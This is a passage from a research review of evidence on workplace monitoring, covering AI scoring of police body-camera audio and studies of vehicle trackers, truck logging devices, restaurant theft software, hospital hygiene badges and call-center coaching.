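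Monitoring calls cut the share of blurred or badly angled photographs by more than 70% relative to the average of 11%. They also reduced faults that the supervisor never mentioned, such as shooting into the light, by about 4 percentage points from an average of around 20%. Check-in calls reduced neither type of fault, so contact with a supervisor was not enough by itself. Monitored herders were 11 percentage points less likely to quit early, but that is only about four people in a group of 34.

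The calls didn't increase the number of submissions, which the project already paid for. They also didn't improve the answers about grass, even though the supervisor gave his most precise feedback on those. He relied on online reviewers of the photographs, who often disagreed because brown grass is hard to tell from dirt. Accuracy rose among herders who said the calls had helped them do the job, but not among those who found the calls confusing. Holding workers to a standard that the monitor can't apply reliably is unlikely to improve their work.

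### Why the calls worked

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that attention to blur should have drawn effort away from other aspects of the photographs, but the opposite happened. Jensen and colleagues believe that the calls made herders feel their work mattered. Monitored herders were somewhat more likely to want to keep the job, and fewer quit. But only about 70% of workers completed the final survey, and no one who had quit completed it.

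Another possible explanation is deterrence. A herder who learns that someone checked yesterday's pictures closely enough to find the blurred ones has reason to think that the same person will notice bad lighting, so the monitoring call may have made herders think any fault was more likely to be noticed. Deterrence would also explain why the improvement faded after the calls stopped, but so would losing a supervisor who seemed to care.

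Teaching is a weaker explanation, because the herders already had three days of training and plenty of practice, and people don't usually forget how to hold a phone steady within weeks. Still, the calls combined observation, feedback and a reminder, so the trial can't isolate the effect of observation alone.

The researchers put the cost of a monitoring call at about $0.84, including the online reviewers. Each call prevented around 4.5 poor photographs, for which the project would have paid about $1.04 in total. The calls therefore saved slightly more than they cost, though this estimate relies on a simple comparison of the groups. The rise in the number of good submissions per day was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for differences between workers. They registered the study only after it had ended, so readers can't check which outcomes they had planned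 to emphasize.

The fall in quitting contrasts with *Money or Monitoring*, the Chinese factory trial in which extra inspections led more workers to quit. The factory workers already had frequent visits, whereas the herders worked alone and may have welcomed a call as evidence that somebody looked at the pictures.

### What short jobs can show about permanent ones

The Upwork job lasted eight hours, and the lacrosse job was shorter. Such trials are good at detecting immediate reactions because the employer can change one message and hold everything else fixed. Permanent employment differs in ways that could make monitoring look better or worse.

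A permanent employee caught slacking could lose a promotion or the job, while a freelancer risks little more than a few hours' pay and perhaps a good rating. The penalty L in the deterrence formula is therefore much larger for permanent employees, so software that has no average effect on freelancers might still discipline office staff. Evidence from the fundraising company is a better guide to office staff because its employees had continuing jobs, but it is imperfect because turnover was high and many could have earned about as much elsewhere.

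Freelancers can also leave easily, and on Upwork the employer can replace them the same day. According to *Clarity Matters When Monitoring Remote Workers*, strong workers were less willing to accept more work from the employer after an unexplained change. An office worker with a mortgage may instead stay and do less, or spend months looking for another job before resigning. A six-hour trial would not record either response.

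Data entry is also an unusually narrow task. The number of correct cells measures nearly everything the employer wants, so workers can't raise their score by neglecting something important. A clinic pharmacist could, and a result from data entry would be weak evidence that pharmacists wouldn't do so.

The psychologist Cornelius König told Scientific American that monitored workers may briefly improve but tend to return to their normal routines. If so, short trials overstate the benefits. They may also overstate the harm if people stop noticing the software, or understate it if being watched becomes more tiring over time. Selection could hide some of the harm too, because people who can't stand screenshots probably avoid freelance jobs that require them, whereas an employer may impose the software on office staff years after hiring them.

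The value of an explanation probably also depends on whether workers have time to find out if it was true. A freelancer has no opportunity to do so, but an employee who is told that call scores are only for coaching, and later loses part of a bonus because of them, will distrust the next explanation.

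## Randomized trials of AI review of police body-camera footage

Most American police officers now wear body cameras. Early trials gave cameras to some officers and not others. In newer trials, every officer has a camera, and some officers or their supervisors also receive scores from software that analyzes the recordings. These newer trials are the most direct field evidence on AI-driven monitoring.

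### Cameras without AI in Washington, DC

In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) studied 2,224 officers of Washington's Metropolitan Police Department. When the department introduced cameras, the researchers randomly chose which patrol and station officers would get one first. Gizmodo reports that the groups had 1,189 officers with cameras and 1,035 without. According to The Lab @ DC, the city's research team, the trial began in June 2015 and the group without cameras got them in December 2016.

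The cameras had very small and statistically insignificant effects on use of force, civilian complaints, other police activity and court outcomes. The trial included enough officers that it would probably have detected a large change. Yokum and colleagues concluded that people should expect less from cameras, particularly in places like Washington.

*Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the available studies and found that cameras had no clear or consistent effect on most officer or citizen behavior. Cameras can reduce complaints, but it is unclear whether this is because officers treat people better or because people report less.

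### Why cameras alone may do little

One explanation is that hardly anyone watches the footage. Michael White of Arizona State University, who later led one of the AI trials, said in Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?* that departments and others can often review less than 5% of it. Ian Adams of the University of South Carolina, a former police officer who led the other AI trials, says an hour of footage takes at least an hour to review properly. In the podcast episode *Policing in the Age of AI with Ian Adams* (Asher, 2026), he says a busy sergeant who has to check five videos a week probably won't choose the six-hour standoff.

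If so, a camera barely raises the chance that an officer is caught for an insult that nobody complains about. This explanation works less well for use of force and complaints, the main outcomes in Washington. Departments are most likely to look up recordings of those incidents, so the camera should have raised the chance of getting caught even if nobody watched the rest of the footage.

The Lab @ DC suggests that the cameras may have had an effect that the trial couldn't detect, because officers without cameras often work beside colleagues who have them. Suppose 100 officers would receive 10 complaints a year without any cameras, and a camera at the scene prevents 20% of complaints. Then 100 officers with cameras would receive 8 complaints, and 100 officers without cameras who spend 60% of their time beside a colleague with one would receive 8.8. The trial would show a 9% reduction in complaints,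 less than half of the true effect.

Cameras could also have changed training and norms across the whole force, which would have improved behavior in both groups. If either kind of spillover was large, complaints should have fallen across the department when the cameras arrived, although many other things can also reduce complaints.

Randomizing shifts instead of officers avoids some of this, because either everyone on duty wears a camera or no one does. Most earlier trials did that, according to Brookings' *Do body-worn cameras improve police behavior?*. But each officer then works some shifts with a camera and some without, and may carry habits from one to the other.

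The Lab @ DC also points out that bystanders in Washington already filmed the police on their phones and security cameras were widespread, so body cameras may have added little. White told KCUR (2017) that the trial was very rigorous but that little change was to be expected from that particular force. Cameras can prevent less misconduct when officers already behave well.

AI can review all the footage, but the systems in the newer trials also grade, praise and coach officers, any of which could change behavior. These trials therefore don't directly test whether cameras fail because nobody watches the footage.

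### How Truleo scores officers

All of the AI trials tested software from the company Truleo. It transcribes the audio from each recording and uses machine learning to classify what the officer and the civilian said. The labels include "explanation", "formality", "directed profanity" and "threat", according to Popular Science's *Police are paying for AI to analyze body cam audio for ‘professionalism’*. Politely asking for a driver's license counts as good, and threatening to break someone's legs counts as bad.

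The software then combines these labels into a rating of the officer's professionalism. Adams told NPR that the rating clearly follows a formula. For instance, officers earn points for using more than 25 words to explain something, according to NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos*.

At the sheriff's department in Richland County, South Carolina, the software analyzes a recording about 10 to 15 minutes after upload, according to the National Policing Institute. It alerts supervisors to events such as searches and uses of force, and to good or bad language. Officers can also have a dashboard that grades their previous day. Officers in the Arizona trial received automatic emails praising them for highly professional encounters or for staying calm with someone who was angry.

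Most of the alerts in Richland County concerned highly professional behavior. That makes Truleo different from the systems in most of the earlier trials, which mainly looked for faults. In Alameda, California, the police chief uses Truleo to clip good moments and send officers compliments. Alameda pays $36,000 a year for it, NHPR reports.

Software that reads only transcripts may miss an officer silently shoving someone, which a supervisor watching the video can see. It may also judge poorly when the question is harder than whether somebody swore. Vital City's *Use AI to analyze bodyworn camera footage* describes other models, trained on judges' assessments of whether police stops were constitutional, that were right more than 70% of the time.

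Suppose a model correctly classifies 80% of both lawful and unlawful stops, and 50 of 1,000 stops are unlawful. It flags 40 of the unlawful stops and 190 of the lawful ones. A supervisor can review 230 stops instead of 1,000 and still find most of the unlawful ones. But a department that disciplined officers for every flag would be wrong 83% of the time. The article therefore recommends using such models to choose which footage people review.

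### The trials in Aurora and Richland County

*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (Adams, McLean and Alpert, 2026) reports two preregistered randomized trials. One was in Aurora, Colorado, where the police department was under a consent decree, a legally binding agreement to reform. The other was in Richland County, which had no such outside oversight. About 220 officers took part in Aurora and 180 deputies in Richland County, according to Truleo's press release *Study: AI-reviewed body cam footage reduces bad behaviors*.

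The researchers randomly assigned officers to one of three groups. One group carried on as usual, officers in the second saw their own results, and in the third the results went to a supervisor, who passed them on. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 73 officers in Aurora and 60 in Richland County.

In Aurora, officers who received feedback engaged in significantly less substandard conduct, such as insults, threats and profanity. In Richland County, highly professional encounters became more common.

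Adams told Asher that sending feedback straight to officers did more to increase highly professional conduct, while sending it through a supervisor did more to reduce bad conduct. The supervisor effect fits the deterrence model, since insulting someone is riskier for an officer when the boss will hear about it. Officers may also learn to explain themselves better by looking at their own results than by hearing them from a sergeant.

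Officers who got feedback knew that software was scoring them, and some told the researchers they were deliberately following its rules. The researchers also had to score the control group to compare the groups. Like the Nairobi minibus trial, these trials therefore measure only the effect of giving people the data, not any effect of recording and scoring everyone.

Adams and colleagues suggest that the two agencies responded differently because Aurora may have had more bad conduct to remove and its supervisors may have felt more pressure to remove it. But with only one agency of each kind, anything else that differed between them could also explain the difference in response.

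Chance could also explain why each agency had a significant improvement in only one kind of conduct, and a different kind in each. Even if the software improved both kinds in both agencies, this pattern would appear about one time in eight if each of the four comparisons had an independent 50% chance of reaching statistical significance. The comparison between feedback routes is better evidence because the researchers randomly assigned officers to those routes within each agency, though the groups were small.

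### How large the effects were

In 2024, The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras* cited the best-known figure from Aurora, a 57% fall in profanity, insults, threats and inappropriate language among 220 officers from July to December 2023. The figure comes from a summary by the researchers and predates the published paper in *Criminology*. Both describe the same experiment, so the 57% fall is not additional evidence beyond the significant reduction reported in the paper.

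If the 220 officers include the control group, as the press release implies, most but not all of them got feedback. The news summary doesn't make clear whether the 57% is the difference between officers with and without feedback or a before-and-after change among all 220. A before-and-after change could partly reflect the reforms under the consent decree.

A percentage reduction also doesn't show how common bad conduct was to begin with. A 57% reduction could mean that the share of recordings in which officers insulted or threatened someone fell from 10% to 4.3%, or from 1% to 0.43%, and the public would notice the second change much less.

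The press release reports an 82% increase in professional behavior in Richland County. Adams recalled in 2026 that deputies used "up to" about 80% more explanatory language. According to the summary that NPR saw, there was a near doubling among deputies who could interact with the system, so the large figure probably describes one of the two feedback groups, perhaps 60 people. An agency that sends the scores only to supervisors should expect a smaller increase.

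### The Arizona trial

White, Malm and colleagues (2026), in *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers*, tested Truleo for six months in two smaller Arizona departments, Apache Junction and Casa Grande, which together had just under 100 officers. The researchers randomly assigned officers to work with or without Truleo, then compared the two groups' professionalism scores, use of force, complaints, stops, arrests and citations.

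In both departments, officers with Truleo were more likely to earn a high professionalism rating, but the differences were not statistically significant. The trial included so few officers that it could easily have missed a moderate effect, so its results neither contradict nor confirm the finding from Richland County.

Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. It also fell significantly in some analyses that pooled the two departments, but those results were sensitive to corrections for multiple comparisons.

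These corrections matter because the trial measured many outcomes, any of which could look significant by chance. The simplest correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of outcomes, which gives about 0.8% for six outcomes.

Suppose a department's control group used force 12 times in six months and an equally large group with Truleo used force 3 times. If every incident were equally likely to happen in either group, chance would produce a gap at least that large 3.5% of the time. The result is significant on its own but fails the corrected threshold. The evidence would be weaker still if one officer were responsible for five of the control group's 12 incidents, because the result would then depend heavily on which group that officer was assigned to.

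White and colleagues also offer a Bayesian analysis, which estimates how likely it is that the software helps, given the data and what people believed beforehand. This can make a mixed result look much better. If an estimated benefit is exactly as large as its standard error, it is far from statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, 32% of the time. But someone who started with no opinion about the size or direction of the effect would conclude that there is an 84% chance the software helps.

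Readers of the Washington trial might reasonably start with more doubt. If they expected an effect close to zero, and were about as sure of that as the new data are precise, the probability would be 76%. Both numbers describe the chance of any benefit, however small, so a police chief can't judge from either one whether the software is worth buying.

The paper also recommends considering whether practitioners find an improvement meaningful. Their views can help decide how large an effect has to be to matter, but they are a poor guide to whether an effect occurred. Adams told Asher about an earlier trial of software that drafts police reports from body-camera audio. About half of the officers who used it said it saved them time, but the department's records showed no time savings.

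### A tool that grades its own effect

In Aurora and Richland County, the same software gave officers feedback and measured whether they had improved. A better score could therefore mean better policing, or only that officers had learned what the software scores highly.

Under the 25-word rule, the number of stops that earn points can rise much faster than the amount of explanation drivers hear. Suppose an officer makes 100 stops, explaining 40 of them in 10 words, 30 in 22 words and 30 in 40 words. Only the last 30 earn points for explanation. The officer then learns the rule and adds five words to each of the 22-word explanations. The number of stops that earn points doubles from 30 to 60, but the average explanation grows by only 7%, from 22.6 words to 24.1, which drivers would hardly notice.

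Real officers may have changed more than that. White says that some in Arizona are "acutely aware" of what earns a praise email and now explain more to the people they stop. Adams wonders whether it matters if officers have just figured out what to do and their attitudes haven't changed, and it may not matter much to a driver who wants to know the reason for a stop.

Some evidence also suggests that it helps when officers explain themselves. NHPR reports that the psychologist Jennifer Eberhardt and colleagues used AI to analyze nearly 600 traffic stops in Oakland and found that stops were more likely to escalate when officers began with orders instead of reasons. But officers may give orders because they already expect trouble, in which case teaching them to begin with a reason would reduce escalation less than the comparison suggests.

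The fall in bad language in Aurora is harder to dismiss, because fewer insults are an improvement even if officers changed only to get better scores from the software. But officers could also improve their scores by recording fewer difficult encounters or stepping out of the microphone's range. Comparing the number and length of each group's recordings would help show whether that happened.

In a better test, trained people would rate a random sample of recordings from both groups without knowing which officers got feedback. *Artificial intelligence in police research* comes close to showing how to do this. The study used a different AI product to score footage that human observers had already coded for a randomized trial of de-escalation training, then compared the results. All five AI measures were correlated with the human ones.

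That is encouraging but not conclusive for Truleo. Long explanations may be a much less reliable sign of courtesy once officers know that their words are being counted. Raters would have to check the scores again after officers had spent some months trying to raise them.

Use of force doesn't have this problem, because Truleo's rating doesn't determine how often officers use force. Departments rely partly on officers to report force, but software that alerts supervisors to it should make it harder to leave out. If that increased reporting, the Arizona trial would understate any real reduction in force. Its result on force is therefore worth testing in a larger trial, even though the evidence so far is fragile. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Process and Outcome Evaluation of Automated Body-Worn Camera Review Technology*, the original plan also included the Arizona Department of Public Safety,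 a large state agency, and results from there could be far more precise.

### Who took part, who paid and what happened afterwards

Randomizing officers within a department allows a fair comparison between them, but the department itself may still be atypical. Richland County's sheriff chose Truleo and said in advance that it would help deputies learn, according to Truleo's *1st Sheriff in the Country to Deploy Body Camera Analytics*. Aurora's interim chief had previously worked for the company, according to CBS News' *Aurora Police Department getting new AI system to review bodycam footage*. Supervisors in such departments may put more effort into using the scores than supervisors elsewhere.

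Seattle's police department canceled its contract for the same product, Truleo, in early 2023, after the police union learned of the trial use from news reports and its president accused the department of spying on officers. Carter reports in *Decision to halt program analyzing Seattle police bodycam video under scrutiny* that civil liberties advocates and some officials questioned the decision. A trial can't show how officers would respond in a department that drops the software before the trial begins, so the existing results probably overstate what an employer can expect from an unwilling workforce.

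The studies also share a funder and a researcher. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, paid for the Arizona trial and says it has also given money to Truleo. Adams's CV (2023) lists a $94,621 grant from Arnold Ventures to study automated body-camera review, with White among the investigators. Preregistration limits how much these ties could have influenced the results from Aurora and Richland County, but it doesn't make a vendor's score a better measure of conduct. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation of Truleo that Arnold Ventures also funded, recommends independent tests of the product's claimed benefits.

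Six months is longer than the freelance trials lasted, but short for a job people may hold for 20 years. Officers could get bored with the dashboard or discover that nobody acts on a bad score. They could also develop better habits that last without the software.

Aurora might have provided evidence on this, since it stopped using Truleo when its one-year, $250,000 contract ended in March 2024. The Denver Post's summary doesn't give a reason, but the first results became public only months later, so the city wasn't reacting to published evidence. If Aurora kept its recordings, researchers could still have people rate samples from before, during and after the contract to find out whether officers went back to swearing.

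## Studies that compare workers before and after monitoring began

Comparing recordings from before, during and after Aurora's contract would show whether officers' language changed, but not whether Truleo caused the change. The better studies of ordinary employers address this problem with difference-in-differences.

### Utah's state vehicles

In early 2017, Utah began fitting trackers to state-owned cars and trucks. The trackers recorded speed, idling, seat-belt use and after-hours trips, and could beep at the driver or alert a supervisor. By June, 1,012 vehicles had trackers. Mace's *The Principal-Agent Problem and Employee Monitoring* compares these vehicles with the rest of the fleet, using records from 30 agencies, starting a year before the program began.

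Mace reports that monitored vehicles were 28% more likely to have an accident in a given month, though the model's coefficient of 0.28 implies about 32%. The trackers may not have caused this difference, because agencies volunteered for the program, and those that drove more or had more vehicles were more likely to join.

Suppose vehicles in the agencies that joined have 9 accidents a month per 1,000 vehicles, both before and after they get trackers, while vehicles in the other agencies have 7 throughout. Monitored vehicles then crash 29% more often than unmonitored ones, although the trackers have changed nothing. Difference-in-differences gives the right answer:

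(9 − 9) − (7 − 7) = 0

Mace did this for all the agencies at once, using a model in which each outcome depends on the agency, the month and whether the vehicle had a tracker. The difference disappeared once the model accounted for each agency's usual accident rate. Selection had made Utah's trackers look bad, the opposite of its effect on the Illinois wellness program.

The trackers may still have changed the number of accidents, because Mace's estimates are compatible with anything from a fall of about 30% to a rise of about 25%.

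Subtracting each agency's usual level removes constant differences between agencies, so Mace is right that those don't bias the comparison. It doesn't remove differences that change over time, so the comparison still assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed in step, known as parallel trends. That assumption is doubtful for at least one Utah agency, which joined shortly after an audit suggested that employees were driving state vehicles for personal use after hours. The audit alone might have made drivers more careful, and a director who had just read it would probably have acted with or without trackers.

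### What Utah saved, and for how long

Mace estimates that monitoring cut fuel costs by 9.6%, maintenance costs by 14% and the cost of the average accident by 40%. The table converts these savings into dollars per vehicle per month, using a 0.7% monthly chance of an accident.

| | Whole period | Without the first six months |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel savings | $14.80 | $9.35 |
| Maintenance savings | $13.92 | None detectable |
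| Accident savings | $5.58 | $6.94 |
| Cost of the program | $25.75 | $25.75 |

Over the whole period, the program saves about $34 a month, a 33% return on its cost (Mace gives 43%, with a range from −28% to 96%). After six months, the state loses about $9 a month on each vehicle because the remaining savings no longer cover the cost.

Most maintenance spending went on tires and brake pads, which wear out faster when people brake and corner hard. The trackers didn't monitor either habit. Mace suggests that drivers didn't know this at first, so they drove more gently in every way, then relaxed once they learned what set off an alarm. Speeding, which did set off an alarm, stayed low.

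Idling also depended on the alarm. In the one agency that used an idling alarm, idling fell from about 400 minutes a month per vehicle to about 50. The agency then removed the alarm from vehicles that have to idle to run equipment such as boom lifts, and the average rose to about 100. Mace interprets this as drivers going back to their old habits, but these drivers had to idle to do their work.

Some of the fuel savings came from managers rather than drivers. Once agencies had the data, they began moving their least efficient vehicles to places where they would be driven less. Most of the estimated savings shrank when Mace compared each vehicle only with itself, which leaves out the savings from these moves. An employer might therefore get part of the benefit from better vehicle records, without monitoring drivers.

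The estimated savings also depend on the comparison group. When Mace weighted the agencies so that monitored and unmonitored ones had similar mileage and fleet sizes, the fuel savings fell to about $6 a month and the total to about $23, less than the program cost even before the maintenance savings faded.

The 40% fall in the cost of an accident is the least reliable result. Mace's model compares accidents in monitored vehicles with all other accidents, and its controls for each agency don't account for some agencies always having cheaper accidents. If drivers at the agencies that joined mostly dent bumpers in parking lots, while drivers at the others hit deer on highways, the estimated effect of the trackers would include that difference.

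Mace found no clear effect on performance reviews, sick leave or vacation, but had these records for only seven agencies. Some employees initially complained about "big brother", though the objections reportedly faded. Drivers in areas without cell phone coverage could use the device to call for help, which probably made it more welcome.

### Why vendors' figures are weaker

Samsara, which sells AI dashboard cameras, has advertised a 73% fall in crashes among its customers. Without a comparison group, this figure is open to the same doubts as Amazon's 35%.

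A vendor's before-and-after comparison may leave out customers who stopped using the product. Suppose 100 fleets have 10 crashes each in the year before they buy cameras that have no effect on crashes. The next year, by luck, half of them have 6 crashes each and the other half have 14. If the fleets with 14 crashes cancel their contracts and the vendor counts only its current customers, it can truthfully report that their crashes fell by 40%.

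Luck and selection probably don't explain all of a 73% fall, but the figure doesn't show how much of it the cameras caused. Utah's simpler trackers almost certainly didn't cause a fall that large, since a fall of more than about 30% doesn't fit Mace's data.

### Truck drivers who obeyed the hours rules and drove faster

American truck drivers may work only a limited number of hours, and many used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which are easy to falsify. On December 18, 2017, the government began requiring nearly all drivers to use electronic logging devices, and in April 2018 it began strictly enforcing the rule. The Department of Transportation had predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

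Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) tested this in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, using data from millions of roadside inspections. Their control group was eight large carriers. According to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, most of these carriers had installed the devices years earlier. The rule therefore changed little for them, but most small firms had waited until they had to comply.

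The devices reduced intentional hours violations, as they were designed to. MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* reports that inspectors found these violations in 10.6% of inspections of independent owner-operators before the rule, 8.0% after it took effect and 6.0% under strict enforcement. Inspections are infrequent, which may be why some drivers kept breaking the rules.

But crashes at small firms did not fall relative to those at large firms, and may have risen. Unsafe driving violations, such as speeding and following too closely, increased. Violations among independent owner-operators rose 43%, from 248 a week in the first eight months of 2017 to 356 a week in the same months of 2018, while those at large carriers rose 6.5%. In the published study, the increase among single-truck carriers was 26%, according to the University of Arkansas.

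Scott and colleagues think drivers were making up for lost time. Most of them earn more if they cover more miles. A driver who used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours at 60 miles an hour would have to average about 65 to cover the same distance in 11. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of shift.

A busy year for freight could also have put more small trucks on the road and more pressure on their drivers. The researchers controlled for total freight spending, the number of registered carriers and the number of inspections, and their conclusion held. These controls largely account for a general boom, but they work less well for one that favored small firms. According to FreightWaves' *DOT*, a Transportation Department report found that hours violations had fallen but that other events made the effect on safety hard to assess.

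A critic quoted in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* accepted the findings on crashes but not those on speeding. Speeding violations had fallen in the critic's own data, which the critic attributed to carriers buying logging devices as part of larger systems that also track speed. The two accounts could both be right if drivers speed more when a device records only their hours and less when it also reports their speed to the office, as happened in Utah.

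### Theft in restaurants

Monitoring one kind of behavior had a better side effect in American restaurants. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 restaurants in five chains that installed Restaurant Guard, software that searched sales records for signs of theft by servers and sent managers a weekly report. In the most common scam, a customer pays for a drink, and the server moves the drink to another table's bill before closing the first one, so the server can collect for it twice and pocket one of the payments.

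The vendor also ran the software on old sales records, so the researchers could measure theft the same way before and after managers began to get reports. The software flagged an average of $108 a week per restaurant. After installation, that amount fell by $24, or 22%. Total revenue rose by $2,975 a week, about 7%, and drink sales rose by $927.

The increase in revenue is surprisingly large for such a small reduction in flagged theft. The software flags only blatant cases, so it may have deterred much more theft than it detected. Pierce and colleagues also argue that servers who could no longer steal worked harder for tips, citing a rise of about $2 in hourly sales per server. At the average tip of 14.8%, each server would have earned about 30 cents more an hour. Flagged theft fell by only 5 or 6 cents an hour, so if servers were only replacing lost income, they must have given up several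 times as much theft as the software had been catching.

Truck drivers and servers both responded to monitoring by shifting their effort to other ways of earning money. Servers' most profitable alternative to stealing was selling more drinks, which benefited restaurants, but truck drivers' best alternative to working illegal hours was speeding.

The comparison is more convincing than Utah's because the order of installation depended on the vendor team's schedule, not on which restaurants had the most theft. Pierce and colleagues also reran their analysis 60 times with randomly reassigned installation dates. At most one or two of these reruns produced a significant effect on any given outcome, about as many as chance would predict, and the false effects were all much smaller than the real ones.

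Those checks make it unlikely that an unrelated trend explains the results, but they can't separate the effect of the theft reports from the effects of everything else that changed on installation day. For example, a manager who begins receiving the reports might supervise everyone more closely. The published version of *Cleaning House* considers four possible reasons for the rise in productivity, including a perceived increase in general oversight.

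Staff turnover explains little of the improvement, since the same servers stole less and sold more. Servers with a record of flagged theft were more likely to leave, but they rarely left within two weeks of a report about them, which suggests that most weren't fired. The deterrence model predicts this pattern when monitoring is accurate, and the vendor had designed the software to avoid flagging honest servers, even if that meant missing some thefts.

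Weekly theft was $7 lower in the first month of monitoring and $48 lower in the third. These figures cover somewhat different sets of restaurants, so they don't prove that the effect was growing, but they give no sign that it was fading.

### Hand washing in hospitals

Three months may be too short to see the effects of monitoring fade. Staats, Dai and colleagues followed hospital staff for up to three and a half years in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (2015; final version 2017). More than 5,200 nurses and other caregivers at 42 hospitals wore badges that recorded each time they used a hand sanitizer dispenser. Caregivers typically clean their hands less than half the times they should.

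According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*, dispenser use rose from 28.4 to 46 times per bed per day when the badges came into use. It kept rising until month 20, then declined, and after three years it was back to its level in the first month of monitoring. The researchers calculated that, at that rate of decline, the benefit would take about ten years to disappear. A six-month trial would have missed the decline, and a study of only the third year could have given the impression that monitoring made hygiene worse.

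Hand washing didn't change among workers without badges, so a hygiene campaign launched at the same time as the badges could explain the increase only if it reached just the workers who were getting one. The later decline has more possible causes, such as staff learning that nobody acted on a poor record, or wards having fewer patients per bed.

In units that stopped monitoring individuals but kept counting how often people used the dispensers, Staats and colleagues found that use fell below its level before monitoring began. They suggest that years of monitoring had crowded out the staff's own motivation to wash their hands. This loss may have become visible only when individual monitoring stopped.

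The units that stopped monitoring weren't chosen at random, though. A manager who drops hygiene monitoring may have lost interest in hygiene or be short of staff, and hand washing could fall for either reason. Staff may also take the end of monitoring as a sign that clean hands no longer matter to the hospital. A trial that switched off the badges in randomly chosen units would rule out the first two explanations, but not the third.

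An employer that tries monitoring and then drops it may therefore end up worse off than before.

### Working from home

Ko and Baek (2025), in *The Effect of Computer Monitoring on Employees' Productivity in Telecommuting Arrangements*, studied an organization that began to monitor the computers of staff working from home. The software counted only the time they spent working. Productivity rose by 7.1% and employees procrastinated less. Low performers improved the most. But significantly more telecommuters left.

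These departures could have contributed to the higher productivity. For example, if 80 of 100 telecommuters complete 100 tasks a week and the other 20 complete 60, the average is 92. If 17 of the slower workers quit and the others keep working at the same pace, the average rises by 7.1%. In this example, turnover alone could produce the whole increase, but only if nearly all the slower workers left. Fewer departures could still account for part of it.

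The larger gain among low performers suggests that individuals did change, since procrastinators presumably have the most to gain from software that doesn't count time away from work. But some people count as low performers only because they had a bad few months, and they would probably have improved anyway. The study's abstract doesn't separate these explanations or give the share of the 7.1% that came from people who stayed.

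The result for low performers contrasts with that of the Upwork trial, where unexplained surveillance reduced low performers' output. Perhaps the telecommuters responded differently because they had continuing jobs to lose.

### AI feedback in a call center

A European financial company used AI monitoring to help its call-center staff improve. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) followed 147 agents in five teams. The agents handled customers' questions about topics such as pensions and unemployment, and most met one-on-one with a trainer about every two weeks.

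Trainers used to prepare for these sessions by picking three calls per agent. Then the company gave them reports from an AI tool that analyzed all of an agent's calls. The tool recorded each call's topic and how long the agent spoke, stayed silent or put the customer on hold. It also looked for filler words such as "um" and hedges such as "maybe". Trainers for two teams got the reports in May 2023, and trainers for two more teams got them in July. The fifth team's trainer got them only after the study period.

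The reports shortened the average call by about 60 seconds, or 9%, in the researchers' preferred estimate. Calls became 17% shorter among agents with less than four months' experience and 7% shorter among the rest. Customer satisfaction rose by about 5%, which gives no sign that agents were simply rushing customers off the phone. The increase is weak evidence of better service, though, because it was only marginally significant and customers rated only 7% of calls.

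New agents get faster even without AI, and the comparison team was much more experienced than the others. If a new agent's average call would have shortened from 700 seconds to 650 over the summer anyway, while a veteran's stayed at 500, the difference-in-differences estimate would include 50 seconds that the AI didn't save. Fouarge and colleagues first estimated savings of 68 and 92 seconds, then got the 60-second figure by adjusting for experience. They also compared the May teams with the July teams, who hadn't yet received the reports and worked at a distant site, and got similar results.

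The adjustment for experience is rough because the company disclosed only whether agents had worked there for up to 4 months, 5 to 12 months, or longer. The study also has only five teams, each with its own trainer, and one unusually good trainer could affect a whole team. The published figures treat the 147 agents as independent, so they probably understate the uncertainty.

The study provides better evidence about training than about surveillance. The AI analyzed calls from all five teams, including calls from before the rollout, and agents never had direct access to the results. Only the trainers' use of the data differed between the teams. New agents also put customers on hold for less time and improved most on the topics they had found hardest. This pattern suggests that they were learning, because fear of getting caught would not teach them the rules on unemployment benefits.

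Surveillance could still have played some part. Trainers who used to hear three of an agent's calls could now discuss any of them, which gave the agent a reason to be careful on every call. To separate the two effects, a company could tell one group of agents that managers would see their scores but give them no extra coaching. Until someone does that, an employer that uses the software for scoring without the coaching has little reason to expect calls to get 10% shorter.

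### Tennis umpires who changed their mistakes

Unlike the call-center tool, which helped agents do better next time, software can also overturn a worker's decision on the spot. In 2006, professional tennis began to let players challenge an umpire's call and have it checked by Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. The whole stadium could see when the umpire was wrong. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares 109 men's matches from before players could challenge calls with 589 from afterwards. Hawk-Eye also recorded the earlier matches, so the researchers could check the umpires' calls against the same standard in both periods.

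Umpires stayed careful even though a machine would correct their mistakes. Among balls landing within 100 mm of the line, their error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower under review, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the kind of mistake they made changed. When a ball landed less than 20 mm outside the line, the rate at which umpires wrongly called it in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. When a ball landed less than 20 mm inside the line, the rate at which they wrongly called it out fell by 4.1 points.

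An "out" call stops play, so if it was wrong, the umpire has to decide whether to replay the point or award it to a player, and someone may object. Correcting a wrong "in" call usually just settles who won the point.

Under review, players got 34% of wrong "in" calls near the line corrected but only 22% of wrong "out" calls. An umpire who cared only about the chance of a public correction would have started calling more balls out. Umpires instead called more balls in, which the deterrence model can explain only if they find having an "out" call reversed at least 1.6 times as unpleasant (34 / 22) as having an "in" call reversed.

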